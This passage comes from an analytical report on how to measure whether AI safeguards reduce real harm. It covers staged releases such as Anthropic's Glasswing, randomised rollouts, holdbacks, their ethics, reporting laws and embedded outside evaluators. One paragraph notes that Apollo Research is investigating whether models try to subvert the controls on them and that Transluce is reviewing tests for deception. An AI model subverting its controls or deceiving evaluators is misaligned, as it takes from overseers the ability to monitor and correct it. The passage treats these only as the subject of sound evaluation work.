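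The real figures are just as ambiguous. VulnCheck has tracked 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic and found that attackers had exploited two, which it takes as a sign that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. But timely patches would also keep the number low, and two is not clearly low. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) studies all flaws publicly disclosed since 2024 and finds that attackers exploit about 1% within two or three months. At that rate, we would expect attackers to exploit about four of the 442, and chance alone would produce two or fewer about 18% of the time.

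Some flaws would have been fixed anyway because other people found them. VulnCheck identified several patches that appeared before Anthropic had reported the flaw, including one for a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL that the security company AISLE had found first. VulnCheck is wrong, however, to cite the more than 1,600 ledger entries marked as duplicates as a sign that outsiders are finding flaws first, because Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as the same bug as another of Anthropic's own findings.

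The ledger could still help researchers estimate how often others find the same flaws. Each entry contains a hash, a digital fingerprint of the finding's details, so outsiders can later confirm that Anthropic had recorded that flaw. They could then count how many of these flaws other people discovered while the details were still secret. But a hash only proves that Anthropic knew of a flaw by the date it published the hash, not how long it had known. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, notes that the ledger went without an update from May until about September, when Anthropic added a large batch, so the hashes can't show whether Anthropic had known of those flaws for months.

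A delay also loses its value once attackers can get a similar model elsewhere. In the first case in the table, suppose that a rival releases one after a month, when defenders have patched only 200 flaws. If 2% of those would have been exploited, the delay prevents the exploitation of four flaws instead of 12.

It is unclear how long Anthropic's lead lasted. A month after Glasswing began, Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026) reported that tests suggested GPT-5.5 was nearly as good as Mythos Preview at finding and exploiting flaws. Mosk cites a US government evaluation with a wider gap, in which Mythos Preview scored 57.2 and GPT-5.5 40.7. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted that many other companies would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months.

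Anthropic's own restriction also had no single end date. On 9 June, nine weeks after the launch, it released Claude Fable 5, a public model of the same class. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Fable 5 had safeguards to stop everyday users from hacking infrastructure, while vetted partners got Mythos 5. Fortune (2026) reports that US export controls then restricted access to both models for about two weeks. An evaluator who treated 9 June as the day attackers gained the capability could therefore be badly wrong.

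*The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) estimates the value of a delay by modeling the release as a game between a lab, defenders and attackers. In its main calculation, the best delay gives defenders about 168 days of exclusive access and lowers the frequency of attacks from 0.34 to 0.27. These numbers depend on assumptions about each side's costs and choices, so they are not evidence that Glasswing prevented attacks.

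### Comparing software with and without early access

Mosk's study is the most direct attempt so far to measure what early access achieved. It compares 13 organisations that had access (the launch partners and IBM, which joined in May) with 267 Chinese firms, which Anthropic bars from all its models. It applies difference-in-differences to monthly counts of disclosed flaws from October 2025 to September 2026.

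Disclosures by the organisations with access rose by about 120% relative to the Chinese firms, or roughly 36 extra flaws per organisation per month. A placebo test using a launch date one year earlier found no effect. The flaws that organisations found in their own products rose from about four a month to 32, which suggests that their security teams were finding more. The rise in disclosures was only about 40% relative to 26 large firms outside China, but that comparison ends in May, before some of those firms may have gained access.

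The evidence on attacks is weaker. Relative to Chinese firms, the share of partners' flaws that attackers exploited within a month of disclosure fell by 0.9 percentage points, from 1.4%. But attackers still exploited about 6.5 of each month's disclosed flaws within three months, the same number as before the launch. Those 6.5 flaws were 1.9% of the roughly 344 disclosed each month before the launch. If disclosures rise by two-thirds, to about 573, the same 6.5 flaws make up 1.1%, so the share falls by 40% even though attackers exploit just as many flaws.

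Mosk's abstract concludes that AI helped defenders fix more flaws "before attackers exploited them", but the paper also says that its analysis does not show that partners got to flaws before attackers would have. Its counts can rule out a doubling of exploited flaws, but not a moderate rise or fall. An effect may also take longer to appear, since attackers probably developed most of this period's attacks before April.

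Anthropic's choice of partners can bias such comparisons in either direction. Large software companies have experienced security teams, so they may patch faster with or without Mythos. They are also more attractive targets. In Mosk's pre-launch data, attackers exploited 2.4% of partners' flaws, compared with about 1.5% elsewhere. These gaps might also have changed without Glasswing, since a company that joins may have been about to invest more in security anyway.

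The Chinese firms are an especially poor comparison group for studying attacks. The first evidence that attackers have exploited a flaw typically appears 175 days after disclosure for these firms' products, but on the day of disclosure for partners' products. A study with a three-month window will therefore miss most attacks on the Chinese products.

Giving some firms early access can also affect the others. Mosk estimates that independent researchers who had worked only on partners' software reported 57% fewer flaws in that software after the launch and about two and a half times as many in other non-Chinese companies' software. This shift raises disclosures in the comparison group, which makes early access look less productive than it is. If attackers moved to less protected software, early access would instead look more beneficial than it is.

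Average patch times can mislead when most flaws are still unpatched. In May, Anthropic said a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, but maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 it had reported. The average presumably covers only those 75. If the other 455 eventually took 90 days each, the average for all 530 would be about 79 days. Mosk finds no sign that partners became slower at fixing flaws, but that result covers only flaws that have been fixed and disclosed. Partners published about 470 extra flaws a month, far fewer than the 10,000 serious ones they reportedly found in the first month.

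A better measure would be the share of all confirmed flaws that each maintainer patches within 90 days, with unpatched flaws counted as failures. For attacks, evaluators should count the exploited flaws in each product, not the share of disclosed flaws that were exploited, because early access changes how many flaws are disclosed.

The best comparison group would be organisations that Anthropic had approved but not yet given access. In June, it selected about 150 more organisations and required each to meet its security standards before getting access. Those still waiting should resemble the new partners more than Chinese router makers do, although the quickest to qualify were probably the best organised. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposes that a neutral third party decide who gets early access. This would stop a company from favouring partners likely to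 produce flattering results, but the third party might still choose the organisations with the most to gain.

Even a perfect match between partners and other organisations would measure the effect of early access, not the effect of keeping the model from attackers, because attackers lack the model in both groups. Evaluators could learn more by following both groups past the general release. Suppose that attackers exploit ten flaws a month in each group's software before the release, then 12 in the partners' and 18 in the other group's. If the two groups would have followed the same trend without early access, it prevented about six exploited flaws a month. The other group's increase of eight a month would be a rough estimate of how many the restriction had been preventing, but only if no rival model or other new attack method had arrived at the same time.

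## What could labs and regulators do to get credible answers?

Anthropic could have chosen at random which of the approved organisations that met its security standards got early access first. Some would have waited a few weeks longer, but researchers could then have compared organisations with and without the model, and the two groups would otherwise have differed only by chance. Randomising is easiest before a launch, and companies can do it in several ways that leave few people unprotected.

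### Building chance into a rollout

Companies already release many safeguards in stages. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports one expert's view that phased launches are an underused source of evidence, because companies often can't give a new product to everyone at once and could plan the order with academics. If the company picks the order at random, the difference in harm between early and late groups is the effect of having the safeguard during the rollout. However, the company can't choose to start with its easiest market, and the comparison ends when the last group gets the safeguard.

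Suppose a safeguard reaches 40 million users in four equal weekly groups, chosen in random order. Over the first three weeks, users with and without it each contribute 60 million user-weeks. Detecting a 20% fall in a harm requires roughly 350 cases among users without the safeguard. A harm that affects 40 in 100,000 users a month would produce about 5,500, but one that affects 10 in a million users a year would produce only about 12. Randomizing the order adds no delay if the rollout would have taken four weeks anyway. Staggering the rollout becomes hard to defend if the company could protect everyone from a serious danger today and waits only to gather evidence.

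Some safeguards are scarce, such as review by trained staff, and should go first to the people at greatest risk. Lee, Sundberg and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Treatment Effects during Resource Allocation via Priority-Queue Randomization*, propose a compromise for public services such as housing. Applicants enter a faster or slower queue by chance, but those with higher risk scores have a better chance of the faster one. Suppose that, among accounts with the same high score, staff review 90% of those in the fast queue and 30% of those in the slow queue, and that 4.4% and 6.2% respectively later come to harm. The effect of a review is then

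(4.4 − 6.2) / (0.9 − 0.3) = −3 percentage points

Labs could randomly assign accounts to a faster or slower review queue and estimate the effect of review on accounts that get one only because they landed in the faster queue. Comparing reviewed accounts with unreviewed ones could mislead, because staff review fewer accounts in busy weeks, which may also be the weeks when users are most distressed. Lee and colleagues assume that the outcome depends on whether people get help by the end of the study, not on how long they wait. That assumption is false for someone in a suicidal crisis, so urgent cases should skip the random assignment.

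A company that wants to leave nobody unprotected can randomise users between two reasonable-looking safeguards. Half of its distressed users might get a model trained to answer briefly and give a hotline number, and half a model trained to keep talking while encouraging them to call. If 60 in 100,000 people in the first group later harm themselves and 45 in 100,000 in the second, the second safeguard led to 15 fewer cases per 100,000 than the first. The experiment can't show whether either is better than no special training, since the first might be causing 15 extra cases while the second does nothing. This design suits refusal training particularly well, because the company can train two versions of a model that differ only in their examples of refusals. The company has to pay to build, test and run both versions, and it should end the experiment once there is good evidence that one is better.

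With a content filter, the company can randomise only the borderline cases. If the filter normally blocks every request that scores 0.80 or more, the company could instead toss a coin for each account whose first request scores between 0.75 and 0.85. This identifies the average effect of a block across that range without fitting the sloping lines that regression discontinuity needs. In the earlier example, in which a block halved a fraud risk of one in 1,000, fitting those lines meant that the study needed more than 500,000 users on each side of the cut-off. With a coin toss, it needs about 131,000 in each group, or 47,000 if no other rule interferes with the toss.

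With 47,000 users in each group, the coin toss would let through about 23,500 users who would previously have been blocked and block about 23,500 who would previously have got through. The first change would add about 12 frauds and the second would prevent about 12. Total fraud would therefore stay the same if the risk is similar throughout the range, but the victims would be different people. Each account would also have to keep its first result, because if every retry brought a new toss, seven users in eight would get through within three attempts.

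A company that is unwilling to let through anything it now blocks can randomize only the requests that score between 0.75 and 0.80, which it now allows. This would show whether a stricter filter helps. It is the only acceptable version of the experiment for requests about biological weapons or sexual images of children.

The last option is a holdback, in which a small random group goes without the safeguard for a limited time. It comes closest to answering the question people usually ask, because it estimates the average effect on all users over that time. It also has a price that the company can calculate beforehand. Let λ be the number of cases expected in the holdback group and δ the share of them that the safeguard would have prevented. If everyone else has the safeguard, their rate is known almost exactly, so an 80% chance of detecting the effect requires roughly

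δλ ≥ 2.8 × √λ, which gives λ ≥ 7.85 / δ²

The holdback causes δλ extra cases, or about 7.85 / δ. For a safeguard that prevents 20% of harm, that is about 39 people. A rarer harm requires a larger holdback, but the number of extra cases stays the same. At 10 cases per million users a month, the company would have to withhold the safeguard from about 10 million users for two months.

A holdback, which withholds a safeguard from some users to test whether it works, suits minor and reversible harms. Thirty-nine extra rude messages would be acceptable for that knowledge, but thirty-nine extra suicides would be indefensible. An independent board should be able to end the holdback early if the results become clear.

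### The ethical argument

People in a holdback have not agreed to go without a protection that the company believes in. If the harm is fraud, the victim may never have used the product and so has no chance to agree. People outside the company may not review the plan either, because US federal rules on human-subjects research apply mainly to federally funded studies. In 2012, Facebook altered the news feeds of about 689,000 users to test whether the emotions in other people's posts affected their own posts, and publication of the results two years later caused an outcry.

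The counterargument is that a company also experiments on people when it gives everyone an untested safeguard, only without a control group. Some well-meant protections do harm. "Scared Straight" programmes took young people into prisons to deter them from crime, but randomised trials found that participants went on to offend more than young people who had not taken part. A new style of refusal could drive distressed users away from help, and a company that launched it for everyone at once might never find out. Michelle Meyer and colleagues found in 2019 that many people object to an experiment comparing two policies even when they would accept either policy for everybody. Such objections can't rest only on the risk to users, because imposing the worse policy on everyone exposes more people to it.

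Universal launches carry risks of their own, but that does not justify withholding a mitigation that a company has strong reason to think will save lives. The case for randomising depends on real doubt about which option is better, so it weakens as evidence builds up. It is strong for comparing two styles of refusal that clinicians disagree about, and very weak for testing a filter that stops a chatbot from giving instructions for suicide.

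Asking for volunteers would solve the problem of user consent. But volunteers would probably be more careful than the users the safeguard is mainly meant to restrain, and their consent would not cover other people who might be harmed.

### What has gone wrong in experiments with AI

Researchers running human uplift studies have already met many of the practical difficulties. These studies measure how much access to AI improves people's performance at a task, such as planning laboratory work. Paskov and colleagues interviewed 16 people who had run such studies or were running them in mid-2025. Of the 16 studies they discussed, 15 were randomised, but the median study had only 110 participants and three had more than 1,000.

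The most distinctive problem was that the AI changed during the research. One expert noticed that the model refused more requests than it had when the team began designing its study, and the team could no longer access the earlier version. The comparison stays fair only if an update reaches both groups equally, and even then the study measures the effect of a changing product. A company running its own experiment can avoid this by keeping both groups on one fixed version, or it can at least record every change.

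Participants in control groups also use AI when they are not supposed to. One interviewee pointed out that a chatbot is easier to get outside a trial than a drug is, since anyone with an internet connection can find one. In an experiment on a safeguard, the usual problem is instead that users assigned to the safeguard can avoid it by opening a second account. Suppose a safeguard would prevent 10 cases per 100,000 users if nobody avoided it, but a fifth of those cases involve people who switch to another account. The experiment would then measure a reduction of 8 cases per 100,000. That is the right figure for the effect of launching the safeguard on that product, but it understates the effect on people who actually face it.

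Participants in uplift studies know whether they have access to AI, so their expectations may affect the results. Users are less likely to notice a small change to a filter, though they could still learn about it from each other online. The people who grade the outcomes should not know which group a user was in.

Companies have one large advantage over researchers who study misuse. These researchers cannot recruit real attackers and have to make do with students or professionals, but a company's randomised rollout includes whoever is misusing the product.

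Secrecy may be the hardest obstacle to remove. The researchers did not expect to publish three of the 16 studies, for commercial or security reasons. One interviewee complained that developers' documents often don't show whether participants had a day or a week for a task. Only one of the 16 interviewees worked for an AI company, so the interviews provide little evidence about what stops companies from running such experiments themselves.

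Legal risk is likely one deterrent to running a holdback. A holdback creates a precise list of people the company left unprotected, which would help anyone who wanted to sue it. A regulator could reduce this risk by approving the plan in advance.

### What the law now requires

Paskov and colleagues note that the European Union's AI Act requires evaluations of the most capable models and that state laws in California and New York require developers to report publicly on safety evaluations. These evaluations mostly test models, so the rules on incidents, monitoring and access to data are more relevant to harm.

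| Law | Position in December 2026 | Main duty relevant to harm | Could it support an estimate of a safeguard's effect? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its Code of Practice | Duties for general-purpose models apply, and the European Commission can enforce them | Report serious incidents and monitor models after launch | Not without data on exposure and a comparison group |
| EU Digital Services Act, Article 40 | In force, with detailed rules on access since October 2025 | Give approved researchers access to internal data | Yes, for services it covers, if suitable records exist |
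| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Report critical safety incidents | No, because qualifying incidents are too rare |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Report safety incidents within 72 hours | No, for the same reason |

Under the AI Act, developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" must track serious incidents and report them without undue delay. The Code of Practice, a voluntary way to show compliance, sets deadlines for a first report that range from two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for serious harm to someone's health, with ten days for a death. Under the Code, developers should also monitor their models after launch, for example by gathering user feedback, and give outside evaluators access to them. A regulator could use the incident reports to spot a new kind of harm. But the reports cover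 only cases in which the company knows or suspects its model was involved, and they include no count of similar people who did not have the safeguard.

Article 40 is much more promising because it lets approved researchers request internal data from very large online platforms and search engines, which the Commission designates when they have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. It expressly allows requests for data to assess the effects of a platform's measures to reduce risk. X is designated, so researchers could ask for hourly counts of requests and refusals, which would help explain the fall in Grok's revealing images. Article 40 does not cover chatbots outside designated services.

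Under Article 40, researchers have to apply for data through a national regulator, and a platform can ask for changes to a request that would expose trade secrets or weaken its security. Article 40 only gives access to data the platform still has, so researchers can't use it to make a platform randomise a rollout or to recover deleted filter scores.

The American laws concern much rarer events. California's SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Companies have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. Such incidents include harm from a catastrophic risk and injury from loss of control of a model. These definitions exclude the ordinary fraud, sexual deepfakes and self-harm that most safeguards target.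 New York amended its RAISE Act to resemble SB 53, but with a shorter reporting deadline.

New reporting duties can make it harder to measure change because they increase the share of cases that enter a record, as the 2024 law on child sex trafficking did. A regulator that wants to know whether safeguards work would gain most from requiring companies to log every change to a safeguard, with the hour it began, the version and the accounts it reached. Companies should also have to report how many people used the product and keep the scores behind automatic decisions long enough to study them. None of this requires companies to publish private conversations. If a rollout will be staged anyway, the regulator could ask the company to randomize the order.

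### Assessors inside the companies

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, was getting access similar to an employee's. The six METR staff use company equipment and work in Anthropic's offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions but can require them to remove some sensitive details.

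Those removals can be extensive. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could still share its main conclusions about risk and describe what kinds of evidence were missing. The assessment concerned how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research, but a study of harm could be redacted in the same way. If a company redacts the number of users in each group, readers cannot check the estimated effect.

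OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November and describes how four organisations are examining the alignment, safeguards and monitoring of its models. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert the controls on them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's internal tests capture behaviour such as deception.

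Critics argue that this falls short of the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objects that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz welcomes the scheme in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) but agrees that it does not meet Altman's commitment.

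Evaluators are also not fully independent. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reports that both companies sought significant control over what evaluators can publish, to protect their trade secrets. Anthropic pays the consultancy Accenture to evaluate it, although *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that the company thinks pooled or government funding would be better. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. This delay is sensible for a security hole, but when a study measures a safeguard's effect, the product may have changed by the time anyone reads the result, so the report should state which version it describes.

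These projects study how models behave and how companies develop and monitor them, so they will not show whether a safeguard reduced harm to the public. But assessors with this kind of access could make a company's own estimate much more credible. They could confirm that the company chose the rollout order at random and used the same detector before and after the rollout. They could also keep the outcome data locked until the company had committed to an analysis.

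OpenAI's first Community Safety Report, on preventing violence, could use that kind of check. Constantin (2026) reports in *ChatGPT teen safety* that the company will publish it in early 2027. According to 三言科技's *OpenAI将于2027年初发布首份安全报告* (2026), a Chinese news item, it will cover the second half of 2026 and include the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards. OpenAI has already disclosed that it referred more than 200 cases to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026, but it gave no baseline, as Rijo (2026) points out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*. An increase in the next quarter could mean more danger, better detection or a lower threshold for calling the police.

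The reporting period is poorly suited to measuring an effect, because OpenAI announced several new measures on 30 October and planned to start introducing them over the following weeks. ChatGPT was to give everyone less detail about past mass attacks, withhold practical information about weapons from teenagers, and end some conversations in which a user seems fixated on violence. OpenAI also strengthened its age prediction. The report will cover at least four months before the new measures and no more than two after, and there is little chance of separating their effects.

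One of these measures will also change the count directly. If someone used to write 20 violent messages in a conversation and ChatGPT now ends it after five, the number of violent messages falls by 75% even if that person is just as dangerous. Counting people instead of messages would avoid this problem. If OpenAI introduced the measures to accounts in an arbitrary order and recorded the dates, it could also compare accounts that received them early with those that received them late.

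### A protocol for claims made without randomisation

Often a safeguard is already in place and was introduced without randomisation. The analyst should then first describe the experiment that would have answered the question, and imitate it as closely as the records allow. The epidemiologists Miguel Hernán and James Robins call this emulating a target trial. The table shows an example for optional parental controls on a chatbot.

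| Part of the study | Ideal experiment | Imitation using existing records |
|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | Teenagers whose accounts are at least three months old and have no controls | The same |
| What it compares | Switching the controls on or leaving them off | The same |
| How teenagers enter each group | By chance | By their parents' choice, with adjustment for earlier use, earlier signs of distress and earlier hospital visits |
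| When the follow-up starts | The day of the draw | The day the controls go on, and the same date for similar accounts without them |
| Outcome | Hospital visits for self-harm over six months, including after an account closes | The same, from records that families agree to share |

The choice of starting date can make useless controls appear to have a large effect. Suppose a study compares 10,000 teenagers who have useless controls with 10,000 who have none, and there are 100 hospital visits for self-harm in each group over six months, at most one per teenager. An analyst counts teenagers as protected only if they kept the controls for at least three months. Fifty teenagers with the controls have a visit in the first three months, and their families close the accounts in response, so the analyst moves them to the unprotected group. That leaves 50 visits among 9,950 protected teenagers and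 150 among 10,050 unprotected ones, and the controls appear to cut self-harm by about two-thirds. Analysts can prevent this by assigning everyone to a group on the first day, as an experiment would.

The analyst should register the main outcome, dates, comparison group and method with someone outside the company before looking at the outcomes. If a mitigation has no effect on any of 20 independent outcomes, there is a 64% chance that at least one will look statistically significant at the 5% level. Registration is less convincing when the company has already seen the data, so it helps if an outsider holds the data.

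The measuring tool has to stay the same too. The analyst can run one version of a classifier, with one grading guide, over stored conversations from both periods, much as the Youth AI Safety Institute reran the same prompts after the launch of ChatGPT for Teens. If a company must replace its detector, it should run the old and new ones side by side for a while. If the old one flags 1,000 conversations in a week and the new one flags 1,300, later readers will know that the switch alone can produce a 30% rise. People should also check random samples of unflagged conversations from each period, because a fixed classifier can still miss new slang.

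The analyst should also run placebo tests, which epidemiologists call negative controls. In 2006, Lisa Jackson and colleagues studied whether flu vaccination reduced deaths among older Americans. During the flu season, vaccinated people had a little over half the death risk of unvaccinated people. Before the season began, when there was no flu for the vaccine to prevent, they had only about 39% of the unvaccinated group's risk, because healthier people had been more likely to get vaccinated.

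For parental controls, the analyst could compare traffic injuries among teenagers with and without the controls. If teenagers with controls have 15% fewer, their parents are probably more watchful in general, which may also explain part of any difference in self-harm. Finding no difference in traffic injuries is reassuring only about confounders that affect both outcomes. Loneliness, for example, might raise the risk of self-harm without affecting traffic injuries.

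The registered plan should also include harm that reaches the same people through other products, since a fall on one chatbot may be displacement.

Finally, the analyst should report how strong a hidden confounder would have to be to change the conclusion. Suppose that, after adjustment, teenagers with the controls have half the rate of self-harm of those without. Imagine a hidden trait that is g times as common in one group as in the other and multiplies the risk of self-harm by g. It can distort the ratio between the two groups by a factor of at most

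g² / (2g − 1)

For useless controls to appear to halve the risk, this factor would have to be 2, which requires g to be about 3.4. A confounder with that value of g is strong, so the company might announce that its result had passed a demanding test.

The test concerns only whether the effect is zero. A weaker trait, with g = 2, gives a factor of 4/3, which is too small to explain away the whole effect. The true reduction could then be anywhere from 33% to 63%, before allowing for chance. If the controls are worth their drawbacks only when they reduce self-harm by at least 30%, a trait with g of about 2.1 could mean that they are not worth using.

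A large estimate can be statistically distinguishable from zero even when part of it is bias, as with the exaggerated Windows estimate in Young and Dillon's study. Analysts should therefore test whether the effect exceeds the smallest one that would justify the safeguard. They should also report the range of effects that would remain if a hidden confounder were as strong as the strongest confounder they measured.

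### The best feasible design for each safeguard

The strongest claim a study can support differs between safeguards because companies control different parts of each rollout. In the table, X stands for the study's finding.

| Safeguard | Best feasible design | Data needed | Who holds the data | Strongest claim that could follow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Random choice between two versions of a model that differ only in this training | Version each account used, later conversations graded in the same way, and surveys or health records with consent | The AI company, plus survey bodies or hospitals | "Over three months, the new training led to X% less self-harm among users than the old training" |
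| Content filter | Random blocking of borderline requests, with one draw per account | Exact scores, filter version, action taken and later fraud reports | The AI company and banks | "Blocking a borderline request prevented X frauds per 1,000 requests", with no claim about the highest scores |
| Age protections | Random order of rollout by region or account, with the protocol above where the rollout is already complete | Evidence of age, dates of each setting, and hospital visits or surveys of teenagers | The AI company, hospitals and statistics agencies | "During the rollout, the protections reduced hospital visits for self-harm by X% among teenagers the company recognised" |
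| Staged release | Random order of access among approved organisations, followed past the general release | Dates of access, patches and exploited flaws in each product | The AI company, software makers and security agencies | "Early access prevented X exploited flaws per organisation", with no claim about the total number of attacks the delay prevented |
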